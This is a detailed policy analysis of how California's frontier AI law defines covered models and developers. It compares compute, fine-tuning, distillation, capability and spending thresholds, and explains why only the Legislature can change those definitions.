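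Compute is still a good indicator of which companies can lead. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that efficiency probably couldn't make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute, and that compute was the biggest factor in who could compete at the frontier. But Epoch was assessing companies' total computing budgets, while the Act's threshold applies to the compute used to train each model.

The evidence is also less damaging to Heim and Koessler's proposal than to the Act. They propose compute as a first filter, which can let through some unremarkable models because someone will examine them afterward. Under the Act, no further examination follows, so whether a model is covered depends only on the 10^26 threshold. Lowering the threshold would not make compute a good final test. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 would cover Kimi K2.5, but it would also cover GPT-4, which came out almost three years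 earlier, used more than three times as much compute, and scored 22 points lower.

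## What changes could the Department recommend?

The Department could recommend keeping the definitions as they are, moving a threshold, specifying whose compute counts, or adding a test of what a model can do or what its developer spends. Commentators have proposed most of these changes, usually without statutory wording and sometimes without a specific number.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report by Scott Singer and colleagues, predicts that the choice of which companies to cover will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It treats the Act mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. If that is the aim, the definitions should cover companies that have important information about dangerous capabilities that the public lacks. That clearly includes a laboratory training one of the world's best models, but probably not a retailer that adapts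 a finished model to answer questions about refunds.

### Keeping or moving the thresholds

If the Department recommended no change, companies could keep their compliance programs, and California's compute threshold would still match those in New York and Illinois. Other legislation might cover some of the models that the threshold misses. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI developers, not just those at the frontier.

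The obvious drawback is that Kimi K2.5 and similar models would stay outside the Act. A defender of the current threshold could reply that the leading companies are probably above it, and that their reports describe dangerous capabilities some months before cheaper models acquire them, which would give the state a useful warning. But the state wouldn't learn from those reports how the developer of a cheaper model had tested it, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back.

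Raising the threshold would keep the Act narrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a standard of 10^26 operations that should rise over time so that it affects only a few systems. The Act has no automatic increase, so the Department would have to recommend each one. A threshold of 10^27 would exclude Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, the only three models with published estimates above the current threshold. The main figure above 10^27 is a forum author's guess about Mythos 5, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether the Act covered any developer.

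Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, the European Union's figure, would bring in about 30 more of the models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. It would cover GPT-4, which is long out of date, but not Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek-V3.2. At the middle estimate of chip costs used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $25 million, which many more companies can afford. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the lighter duties, so the burden on startups would be smaller than one might expect from the number of new models.

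Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations would be a more cautious change. By Epoch AI's estimates, it would cover GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 but not GPT-4. However, the estimates for both newer models are only about 30% above that threshold, and they could easily be wrong by more than that.

Any new number would also become outdated quickly. Arnold and Bernardo warned that fixed numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only about 17 months of growth.

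Moving the revenue threshold would change little for now, because no company with revenue below $500 million is publicly known to have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

### A threshold that follows the largest training run

The Department could recommend a formula instead of a new number every year. For example, the law could define a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with "more than one-tenth of the computing power used in the largest publicly known training run as of January 1". Epoch AI used the same cutoff to count models near the frontier of compute.

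*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), which surveys definitions of frontier AI, reports the argument that tying thresholds to the largest training runs may keep the number of regulated models manageable. Epoch AI's forecast supports this. In its middle scenario, only 11 of the models released in 2030 would pass the one-tenth test.

Deciding which run is the largest would be difficult, and the formula could lower or raise the threshold depending on which estimate the state accepted. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25, half the current figure. The forum guess about Mythos 5 would put it at 1.3 × 10^26, somewhat higher than today's.

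Better compute records would help, but the state doesn't have them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that compute rules such as the EU AI Act and Biden's executive order rely on figures that developers report themselves. Neither established an independent technical way to check the totals or find undisclosed training runs. California could require developers to report their compute confidentially, but that would create a new duty, not just change a definition.

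Companies would also need to know the threshold before they started training, so the state could publish a figure each January for runs that begin that year. A bigger problem is that the threshold would rise as companies spent more on compute, and the formula would miss efficient models more often. If the largest known run grew from 5 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 operations in a year, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26. A model that matched the leading models with 10^26 operations would no longer be covered, because a competitor had used more compute.

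### Counting the teacher's compute

Curl suggests that the Department may need to count a teacher model's compute toward a distilled model's total, so that developers can't use distillation to avoid the Act. The definition of "frontier model" might include this sentence: "If a developer trains a model primarily to reproduce the outputs of another foundation model, the total includes the computing used to train that other model."

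For the 40-billion-parameter student described earlier, this would raise the total from about 2.2 × 10^24 operations to about 1.04 × 10^26, just above the threshold.

Changing that definition alone would cover a laboratory that distills its own model, but not an unrelated company that pays for access to the teacher model. The definition of "frontier developer" depends on what "the person has used", and only the laboratory has used enough compute to qualify. To cover the unrelated company, the Department would have to recommend changing both definitions.

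The unrelated company may also be unable to find out how much compute the teacher took. Curl acknowledges this problem and that the change would blur the line between models. The Department could limit the rule to cases where the developer knows, or could reasonably find out, that the teacher is a frontier model. It could also set a minimum, such as one billion tokens of the teacher's output, so that a few chatbot answers in a web archive would not count. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, so a much higher minimum would miss real cases.

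Even a careful rule would leave hard cases. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes a hypothetical developer that uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design using too little compute to cross the threshold. Much of the new model's ability comes from the old one, even though it does not imitate it, and the draft wording above would not count the old model's compute. A broader rule might count it, but someone would then have to decide how much of the discovery to attribute to the model rather than the engineers.

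### Companies that only fine-tune

The Department could settle the Airbnb question directly by setting a minimum for fine-tuning. As a precedent, SB 1047 set a minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations. The bill's final text also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million (reprinted in Bullock et al., 2024, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*). At the middle estimate of today's costs, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $75 million, so the cost condition would rarely exclude a model that met the compute minimum.

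SB 1047's minimum is too high to close the gap that arises when two companies build a model in stages. In the earlier example, the second company added only 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, so it would still fall below that minimum, and nobody would be responsible for the finished frontier model.

A minimum of 10^25 operations would cover that company without affecting ordinary customers of open-weight models. Fine-tuning a model with one trillion active parameters on one billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of that minimum. The amendment might read: "A person who modifies another person's foundation model is a frontier developer only if the model's total computing exceeds 10^26 operations and the person's own modifications used at least 10^25." In these cases, the amendment would have to replace the existing condition about the person's own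 compute, which would otherwise still exclude the second company.

Curl prefers a middle path in which the Department would count all the compute behind a model but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business. That would leave out Airbnb without exempting AI companies that build on open-weight models.

He gives no figure for "substantial". Michigan's House Bill 4668 could supply one. According to the Reason Foundation, the bill replaces the compute threshold with spending thresholds. It covers developers that spent at least $100 million over the past year and put at least $5 million into one model. California could use the $100 million figure and require a frontier developer to have spent more than that on developing foundation models in the preceding calendar year.

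With a numerical threshold, nobody would have to argue about whether a carmaker with 300 AI researchers is an AI company. Its accountants would instead have to decide how much of those researchers' work went into foundation models and how much into self-driving cars. That still requires judgment, but companies already make similar judgments when they claim research tax credits.

The two approaches would treat some application developers differently. A company that spends $150 million a year on AI and lightly fine-tunes a large open-weight model for programmers would be a frontier developer under the business test but not under the minimum for fine-tuning. The business test is better if the state wants a report from every major AI company that releases a powerful model, and the minimum is better if it mainly wants evidence from whoever gave the model its abilities.

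### Testing what a model can do

A capability criterion would cover a model based on what it can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. The Center for Data Innovation argues that compute thresholds can subject models with identical capabilities to different rules. It therefore wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to maintain a federal definition based on capabilities, in consultation with the private sector. The Department could recommend a similar definition for California without waiting for Congress.

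California has tried to write a performance-based definition before. According to Bullock and colleagues, the May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to a 2024 model above that threshold. The performance test was meant to keep the law useful as training became more efficient. But the comparison was strange because no such 2024 model was on the market. The Center for Data Innovation says Grok 3 was the first to cross the threshold, in February 2025.

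A standard fixed at 2024 performance would also have covered more and more ordinary models as the field advanced. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly later removed the capability test and added a $100 million cost floor. Bullock and colleagues note that this reversed the effect, since the capability test had brought efficient models under the law and the cost floor removed cheap ones.

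A relative definition would suit the Department's target better. Following the definitions in *Frontier AI Auditing* and from the Frontier Model Forum, the Department could define "frontier model" as "a foundation model that performs at least as well, on designated general tests, as the best model that was widely available 12 months earlier". The best open-weight models lag by four months on average, so Kimi K2.5 would very probably have met this definition when it was released. GPT-4 would have stopped meeting it long ago.

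The designated tests could measure danger instead of general ability. For example, they could measure whether a model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a criterion from Biden's executive order. But a danger test would fit better in the separate legislation that the Department may suggest, because models well behind the frontier can meet such a criterion and the Department's targets don't extend to those models.

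Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about which properties make a model dangerous and how to measure them. Those properties would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. If finding a dangerous capability brought legal duties, a developer would also have a reason not to look for it. That would be a serious drawback, because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these models.

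This objection is weaker against a test of general ability. Developers publish good scores on mathematics and programming tests to attract customers, so hiding them would lose sales. Showing that a model can help make a nerve agent attracts no customers, so a test for dangerous capabilities would probably need outside evaluators. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a cautiously drafted rule might reasonably impose some duties on a developer whose model clearly has highly dangerous capabilities.

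Under a capability test, developers would still learn late whether a model qualifies. The test would also require a new definition of "frontier developer". The present definition requires that a person has used enough compute to meet the model definition, a condition that would make no sense if the model definition no longer mentioned compute. Deleting the condition without replacing it would remove the best argument for leaving Airbnb out.

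### Covering companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would first decide which companies to cover. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only spending on general-purpose models with abilities comparable to human reasoning counts, so a bank's spending on a fraud-detection system wouldn't. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration and say lawmakers could change it or count only spending on compute.

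Supporters of a spending threshold for companies argue that the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models, and that legislators can follow budgets more easily than training methods. A high threshold would spare startups. Covering the whole company would also address risks that no test of a single model can detect. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or run dozens of small models together as one powerful system.

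With a spending test, companies would know early whether the definition covers them, because they set budgets in advance. The test would also cover laboratories that have raised billions of dollars but have almost no revenue.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the risk that a company would split its spending among several legal entities. They argue that courts and regulators already know how to disregard such arrangements, and that the few companies at the frontier would struggle to hide one. California's definition of "large frontier developer" already combines a company with its affiliates, and the Department could recommend applying the same rule to spending.

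Low-cost developers are a more serious problem. Denain and Wu put research compute at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. These figures exclude salaries but are far below $1 billion. Both companies' total spending would probably meet Michigan's $100 million test. Z.ai would also meet the $5 million condition, since the middle estimate of GLM-4.7's training cost is about $11 million.

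Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a spending test might be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. They say they have no very good answer for how to regulate those developers, but maintain that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks. Their reply is fair in the context of the Act, since the Legislature also put off the question of smaller companies.

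A pure spending test would nevertheless fit the Act badly, because the Act would still need a way to identify frontier models. The Act's transparency reports and incident reports concern those models, and the Department's target for "frontier developer" is the companies that develop them. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a mixture of model and company tests a possible intermediate step. California could take that step by changing only the definition of "large frontier developer," which could mean a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the preceding calendar year.

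The federal FRONTIER Act also sets a $1 billion spending threshold, but counts spending over 36 months. A laboratory that spends $400 million a year would meet the federal threshold but not California's annual one. Using the 36-month period would cover more well-funded laboratories and make it easier to align California's definition with federal law if Congress passed the bill.

### Combining compute and capability

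The Department has to correct two opposite errors, missing efficient models and covering old ones, so it matters how it combines the compute and capability tests. If the Act covered models that were either above 10^26 operations or within a year of the best in capability, it would add efficient models such as Kimi K2.5 but keep every old model above the threshold. If it required both, it would drop the old models but still miss the efficient ones. Using the same capability test to fix both errors would mean covering exactly the models that pass it, regardless of compute.

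The Act could still use compute to classify models early. It could presume that any model above 10^26 operations is a frontier model from the start of training, until its developer shows that it performs worse than the best model widely available 12 months earlier. A model below the threshold would become a frontier model if an independent evaluator found that it performed at least as well as that earlier model. The EU AI Act also lets a developer rebut a presumption based on compute. Bommasani and colleagues favored a similar order.

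*Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests extending its approach by using several thresholds, any one of which would be enough. One would measure general capabilities, and the others would measure specific kinds of risk. In California, the risk thresholds would raise the same difficulty with models behind the frontier, and a specialized biology model might not be a foundation model.

The presumption would be simple for most large developers, who could count their compute and prepare to comply. Cases near either threshold would be harder, because someone would have to choose the tests, pay the evaluators and decide whether a developer had rebutted the presumption, and the Act gives no agency those jobs.

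### How the options compare

| Option | Known before training? | Simplicity | External verifiability | Fit with the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Usually | High, except for fine-tuning | Low when compute is secret | Low and falling |
| Raise to 10^27 | Usually | As now | Low when compute is secret | Drops older models; misses more efficient ones |
| Lower to 5 × 10^25 | Usually | As now | Low when compute is secret | Adds some leading models; keeps more old ones |
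| One-tenth of the largest known run | Yes, if the state publishes a figure | Moderate | Low; depends on other companies' figures too | Drops older models; misses efficient ones |
| Count the teacher's compute | Often not, for someone else's teacher | Low | Low | Better for distilled models |
| Minimum of 10^25 for fine-tuning | Usually, if the base model's compute is known | Fairly high | Low to moderate | Leaves out ordinary customers |
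| Curl's middle path | Usually, if the base model's compute is known | Moderate | Low to moderate | Better for companies; models still depend on compute |
| Within a year of the best model | No, only a forecast | Low | High once outsiders can test the model | High |
| $1 billion in research spending | Yes, from the budget | Moderate | Moderate; auditors can check | Good for the largest companies; misses cheap rivals |
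| Compute presumption plus capability test | Yes above 10^26; no below it | Low | High for released models | High |

No option does well on every criterion. A capability test matches the frontier best, but it can determine whether a model is covered only later than the other options can. Options that rely on compute alone are all hard for outsiders to check.

For a first report, the minimum for fine-tuning and the spending alternative for large developers look like the safest changes. Both address known problems in the text, and neither would change the 10^26 threshold that California shares with New York and Illinois. But they would not cover efficient models such as Kimi K2.5. If the Department thinks this gap is the most urgent problem, it will have to recommend some kind of capability test, because a compute threshold low enough to cover Kimi K2.5 would also cover many ordinary models.

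### Four developers under three proposals

Four invented developers show how much the choice matters:

- A large laboratory has trained one of the world's best models with 8 × 10^26 operations. It has $20 billion in annual revenue and spends $15 billion a year on AI research and development.
- A laboratory with no revenue spends $1.5 billion a year of its investors' money. It has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but the model is 15 months behind the best.
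- A retailer with $30 billion in revenue has fine-tuned an open-weight model, adding 6 × 10^21 operations to the original 1.5 × 10^26. The model is six months behind the best, and the retailer spends $40 million a year on AI.
- A distiller with $200 million in revenue has used 8 × 10^24 operations to imitate a model trained with 5 × 10^26. Its model is only four months behind the best, and it spends $300 million a year on AI research and development.

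The first proposal is Curl's middle path, which would count the teacher's compute and use $100 million in annual spending as the test of a substantial AI business. The second is Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which would treat every company that spends more than $1 billion a year as a large frontier developer. The third would cover models within a year of the best and remove the condition about the developer's own compute. The first and third would keep the revenue threshold.

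| Developer | Current Act | Curl's middle path | $1 billion spending test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| Laboratory with no revenue | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Not covered |
| Retailer | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly a large frontier developer |
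| Distiller | Not covered | Frontier developer | Not covered | Frontier developer |

Only the large laboratory has the same duties under every proposal. Curl's middle path would cover the distiller, because its compute total would include the teacher's 5 × 10^26 operations and its spending passes $100 million. It would not cover the retailer, even though the Act would count all the compute behind the retailer's model, so nobody would need to argue about which reading of the current text is right.

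The spending test moves the laboratory with no revenue into the group that has the heaviest duties and faces the civil penalty. It leaves out the distiller, which has the better model. Lowering the spending threshold to $100 million would bring in the distiller and still exclude the retailer, but it would also cover other companies that spend that much on mediocre models.

The capability test does the reverse, dropping the laboratory with no revenue, whose model has fallen too far behind, and adding the distiller. The laboratory's next model might qualify it again, but it wouldn't know whether it was covered until that model was nearly finished. The test could also cover the retailer, because its model passes, fine-tuning is arguably a kind of training, and its revenue is far above $500 million. The Department could prevent that by keeping a minimum of 10^25 operations for companies that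 modify someone else's model. The distiller would still be covered, because it trained a new model of its own.

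## Why can only the Legislature change the definitions?

The three definitions are part of a statute, and California's constitution requires another statute to change any of them. Article IV allows the Legislature to make law only by statute, and to enact a statute only by passing a bill. SB 53 requires the Department to report on the definitions but does not authorize it to make rules about them. If the Department recommended a threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations on January 1, 2027, the threshold on January 2 would still be 10^26, and a company whose best model took 7 × 10^25 operations would still have no duties under the Act.

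Under section 22757.14, reprinted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the Department "shall make recommendations" and "shall submit a report to the Legislature". It is therefore wrong to say that the Department "can update" the definitions. ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law*, a law firm's summary for clients, correctly describes a duty to "recommend updates to the law", although that duty covers only three of the law's definitions.

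The Act lets a different agency, the Office of Emergency Services, adopt regulations that designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as acceptable substitutes for state requirements. According to the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the federal rules must be at least as strict as California's. Because the Act expressly gives that office rulemaking power, a court would be unlikely to find that the Legislature had given the Department the same power without saying so.

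The Department can't change the definitions by publishing an interpretation. If its report said that a company fine-tuning someone else's model should count only its own compute, companies and judges might find this persuasive, but they wouldn't have to follow it. If the Attorney General sued, a court could settle what the existing words mean, but it couldn't replace 10^26 with a different number. An ordinary executive order from the governor couldn't do so either.

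Voters are the one real exception, because the constitution lets them pass statutes by initiative. In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed initiative that would create a California AI Safety Commission with authority over "frontier AI companies". The measure has its own definition of these companies, based partly on whether they do substantial AI research and development in California. An initiative would be a poor way to keep a number current, because its backers must collect hundreds of thousands of signatures and the Legislature generally can't amend the result without voter approval unless the initiative allows it.

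### What the Legislature could have delegated

The constitution did not require the Legislature to reserve the power to change the definitions. California courts allow the Legislature to leave details to an agency if it decides the basic policy and gives the agency adequate guidance.

The leading case is Kugler v. Yocum, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1968. Firefighters in Alhambra, a city near Los Angeles, had proposed a local law that would pay them at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. Opponents argued that this would hand Alhambra's power over salaries to two other governments. The court disagreed because the proposed law itself made the basic decision, that Alhambra's firefighters should earn as much as their neighbors, and the Los Angeles figures would only supply the amount. The court also saw a safeguard in the fact that Los Angeles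 had to pay those wages itself and had no wish to overpay.

Later decisions applied the same approach to agencies with far more discretion. In Carson Mobilehome Park Owners' Association v. City of Carson (1983), the court upheld a rent-control law that had a local board weigh a list of factors to decide whether rent increases were fair. In Gerawan Farming v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board (2017), it upheld a state law that lets a mediator set the terms of a first contract when a farm employer and a union fail to agree.

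By that standard, the Legislature could very probably have told the Department to adopt new definitions by regulation, because it had already decided which duties to impose and on what kind of developer. The three targets and five considerations in section 22757.14 give at least as much guidance as Carson's list of factors. A law directing the Department to regulate "whichever AI companies it considers important" would be much more vulnerable, because the Department would be making the basic decision.

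Kugler also suggests that the Legislature could adopt a formula, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run. The threshold would then depend on decisions that other people make for their own reasons, as the Los Angeles salaries did. A laboratory would be unlikely to spend another billion dollars on training just to raise California's threshold for its rivals. But it could more easily keep its largest run secret, so the safeguard would be weaker than in Alhambra, where anyone could look up a Los Angeles firefighter's salary.

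### How a rulemaking power became a report

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let an agency update its main definition. An early draft gave the Department of Technology a regulatory role. According to the summary on LegiPlex, a legislation-tracking site, the draft would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the Department. Developers would have sent it annual certificates of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury.

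Lawmakers later moved the work to the Government Operations Agency and a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have updated the definition of a "covered model" by regulation, with the board's approval, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. If it missed the first deadline, the definition in the statute would have stayed in force until the agency acted, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

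The agency could change the compute threshold but not the bill's minimum costs, such as $100 million for a newly trained model, which rose only with inflation. At the middle estimate of chip costs used earlier, training Kimi K2.5 took about $15 million of computing, so the bill would not have covered that model however low the agency set the compute threshold.

In his veto message, Newsom nevertheless complained that SB 1047 was too rigid. "Adaptability is critical", he wrote, and any effective framework had to keep pace with the technology. Annual changes to the compute threshold would not have addressed his main objection, that the bill focused on the largest models. But its definitions would have been easier to update than those in SB 53, which he signed a year later.

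SB 53 originally had a rulemaking power too. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the July 2025 version allowed the Attorney General to adopt regulations redefining "large developer" by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. Until the first regulation, the default threshold was 10^26 operations. The power did not extend to smaller developers or those well behind the frontier.

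That version had no fixed minimum cost, so the Attorney General could have extended the definition to a well-resourced company that built one of the world's best models with 10^25 operations. The first such regulation could have been in force on the day the Department's first report is now due.

The amendments of September 5, 2025 replaced the Attorney General's power with the Department's annual report. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The list also included dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and ending whistleblower protection for contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology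 industry.

It is less clear who wanted this change, or why. The letter the committee quoted from three business groups did not discuss the Attorney General's power, but it responded to the September 5 text, which no longer contained that power. The groups complained that the bill left out small developers with dangerous models, which would be an odd complaint if they were mainly worried about an agency covering too many companies. The committee heard the amended bill on September 11, less than a week after the amendments, and warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

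The replacement also did little to meet the request of the experts Newsom had convened, who had asked policymakers to ensure that "mechanisms exist" to change both the numbers and the metrics. The Legislature already had such a mechanism, since any member can introduce a bill to amend a definition. The review adds evidence and an annual deadline for presenting it, which may well make a bill more likely, but it creates no new way to change the law.

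### Arguments over delegation

One argument for letting an agency change the definitions is that AI develops faster than the Legislature can amend them. Responses to the Department's call for input were due before June 1, 2026, and an ordinary bill based on the resulting report would take effect on January 1, 2028, 19 months later. At the fivefold annual rate that Epoch AI measured, the largest training runs would grow about 13-fold in that time. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of almost six.

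An agency would change the definitions faster than the Legislature, but perhaps not by as much as supporters of delegation would like. Under California's ordinary rulemaking procedure, the agency must publish its proposal and allow at least 45 days for comments. Another state office then has 30 working days to check that the rule is lawful, clear and necessary. If all went smoothly, a new threshold proposed in early January could take effect on July 1, six months before an ordinary bill passed that year would. The agency would lose much of that advantage if it had to study the economic effects at length or rewrite the proposal after comments.

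The bigger advantage is that an agency required to review the rule each year has to reach a decision. A bill needs support from at least 41 Assembly members, 21 senators and usually the governor, and it can fail because lawmakers run out of time or want something in return. A bill lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations could easily lose out to bills that voters care about more.

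Expertise is a more doubtful reason. The Department's usual work includes approving and overseeing the state's own information technology projects, which does little to prepare it to judge how much reinforcement learning has changed the relationship between compute and capability. The Attorney General's office has experience enforcing laws, but not obviously measuring AI models. Either could hire specialists, and an agency that did this work every year would presumably get better at it. Legislative committees can call the same specialists as witnesses, but they have only a few hours for each bill.

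The first argument against delegation is accountability. The definitions determine which companies face duties and fines, and voters can hold legislators responsible for that choice more easily than a technology department director appointed by the governor. This objection has less force against the July 2025 version, which would have given the power to the Attorney General, whom Californians elect. The problem with that version was that the Attorney General also brings the lawsuits, so the same office would have decided both whom the law covered and whom to sue.

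Companies also want to know the rules before they commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run. A bill gives them some warning because it is public for months and usually takes effect the following January. An agency might change a threshold during a run, but lawmakers could prevent this by requiring a delay (the federal FRONTIER Act would require 180 days) or by applying a new threshold only to runs that start after it takes effect.

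The fear that an agency will gradually expand the law is harder to answer. An agency with a growing staff may find reasons to regulate more companies, and a company just outside the definition could never be sure of staying there. Arnold and Bernardo, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organization, still wanted updating to be easy. To guard against expansion, they proposed limiting what whoever makes the updates could do, for example with the purpose clause described earlier.

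The July 2025 version of SB 53 followed this approach fairly closely, with its own list of limits on the Attorney General. The Legislature could have limited the power further, for instance by letting an agency set the compute threshold only between 10^25 and 10^27 operations and barring it from changing the revenue test. A company with a model trained using 10^24 operations would then have known that no regulation could cover it.

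A narrow power of this kind seems better than the present arrangement for changing numbers, which need frequent attention and rarely raise new questions of principle. But the Legislature should probably make the choices involved in replacing compute with a capability test itself, because they are close to the law's basic policy. It would also have more reason to keep control of the definitions if it adopted the tougher duties that the Newsom administration proposed in November, because a mistake would then expose a company to compulsory outside checks and emergency shutdown orders as well as more paperwork.

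### From recommendation to law in 2027

Suppose the Department sends its first report to the Legislature on January 1, 2027, recommending a threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations. To adopt it, a member has to introduce a bill. Lawmakers don't need to wait for the report, since they often introduce a bill with little in it and fill in the substance later. If 2027 follows the pattern of 2025, the schedule would look roughly like this:

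| Step | Likely timing |
|---|---|
| A member introduces the bill | By late February |
| Policy and fiscal committees in the first house consider it | February to May |
| The first house votes | By early June |
| Committees in the second house consider it | June to August |
| Both houses agree on the final text | By mid-September |
| The governor signs or vetoes it | By mid-October |
| The new definition takes effect | January 1, 2028 |

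The constitution causes some of the delay. Except for the budget bill, a committee can't hear a bill until the 31st day after its introduction unless three-quarters of the house agrees to waive the wait. Without a waiver, a bill introduced on January 4 can't be heard before February 4. The final text must also be public for 72 hours before a vote, except in an emergency that the governor declares. If the second house amends the bill, the first house has to vote on it again. If the governor vetoes it, each house needs a two-thirds vote to override.

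SB 53 followed this schedule. An Assembly committee was still rewriting it in July 2025, lawmakers amended it again in September, and it took effect in January 2026. A bill that changed one number would be far simpler, but it would still not take effect until the following January unless lawmakers used a faster route.

The usual way to change the law faster is to include an urgency clause, which lets a bill take effect as soon as the governor signs it. Legislators must explain in the bill why public peace, health or safety requires it immediately, and two-thirds of each house (54 Assembly members and 27 senators) must vote for it. If the governor signed such a bill on May 1, the new threshold would apply eight months earlier than under an ordinary bill. A two-thirds majority for an AI bill is plausible, since the Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none, but a change that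 covered new companies would attract more opposition.

In the forum post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) also mentions using the budget. Bills that carry out the state budget can take effect immediately with a simple majority. They must contain an appropriation and relate to the budget, so lawmakers would probably have to pair a new definition with funding to administer the Act. This would be quicker than an ordinary bill but could leave less time for public scrutiny.

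A bill that missed the September deadline could still pass in 2028, because the Legislature works in two-year sessions, but a new definition would then ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2029. By that date the Department should have sent two more reports. Even if the bill met the deadline, the Department's second report would be due on the day the first report's recommendations could ordinarily take effect, so it would have to review the new definitions before anyone had used them.

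Section 22757.14 does not require the Legislature to hold a hearing, vote on the Department's recommendations or explain why it rejected them. If lawmakers ignore the report, the definitions stay as they are and the Department begins another review for the following January.

Two other annual reports, also starting January 1, 2027, may give lawmakers more reason to pay attention to the frontier definitions if they include several serious cases. The Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must send them a summary of whistleblower reports. But developers are only required to report incidents involving frontier models. Reporting is optional for other models, so the summaries could easily miss a dangerous model below the threshold.

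### The November recommendations and the new governor

The Department's first report will reach the Legislature at a good time for amendments, because the state is already considering bigger changes to its AI safety laws. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom's September executive order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch". Constantin says OpenAI opposed SB 53, but the company has since asked California to strengthen it.

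The Government Operations Agency published its recommendations in an 85-page report in November. It had consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. According to the Governor of California's summary, developers would undergo independent checks throughout training, development and deployment, and would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models.

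The recommendations also address which companies the law should cover. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, agreed that "significant investment in AI R&D" should be enough to make a company a large frontier developer regardless of its revenue. Its statement appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favorable reactions. In the same collection, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, praised the report for "fixing scoping in existing state laws".

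Such a change would resemble the spending alternative for large developers discussed earlier, and it also would not cover efficient models such as Kimi K2.5. AVERI doesn't give a figure for "significant" in its comment, and the choice of figure would matter a great deal.

The Department is part of the Government Operations Agency, which has already endorsed changing one of the three definitions the Department is supposed to review. The Department could still disagree, or recommend a particular number after checking it against the five considerations. If it simply agreed, legislators would have two state reports supporting the change, but the second would not be independent confirmation.

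Newsom won't be governor when most of these bills come up for a vote. His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office on January 4, three days after the Department's report is due. CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported in September that neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm policies on AI safety. But in the statement that the Governor of California published in November, after he won the election, Becerra called the recommendations a starting point and said he intended to "move quickly with the Legislature" on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. He said the change would begin in January.

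His list does not include the definitions, although he left room to "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to". The omission may not matter much, because any bill that gives developers new duties has to specify which developers it covers. But it does mean that the incoming governor had not publicly committed to act on the Department's report, as opposed to the agency's.

Wolffe (2026) reported on December 1, in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, that Newsom said four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the November recommendations. Senator Jerry McNerney had separately proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker had proposed a bill to pace AI development. Newsom planned to issue an executive order the following week so that state agencies could start preparing for these laws before the Legislature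 passed them. Such an order could direct an agency to draft forms or plan for new staff, but it could not bring a company under the definition of a large frontier developer.

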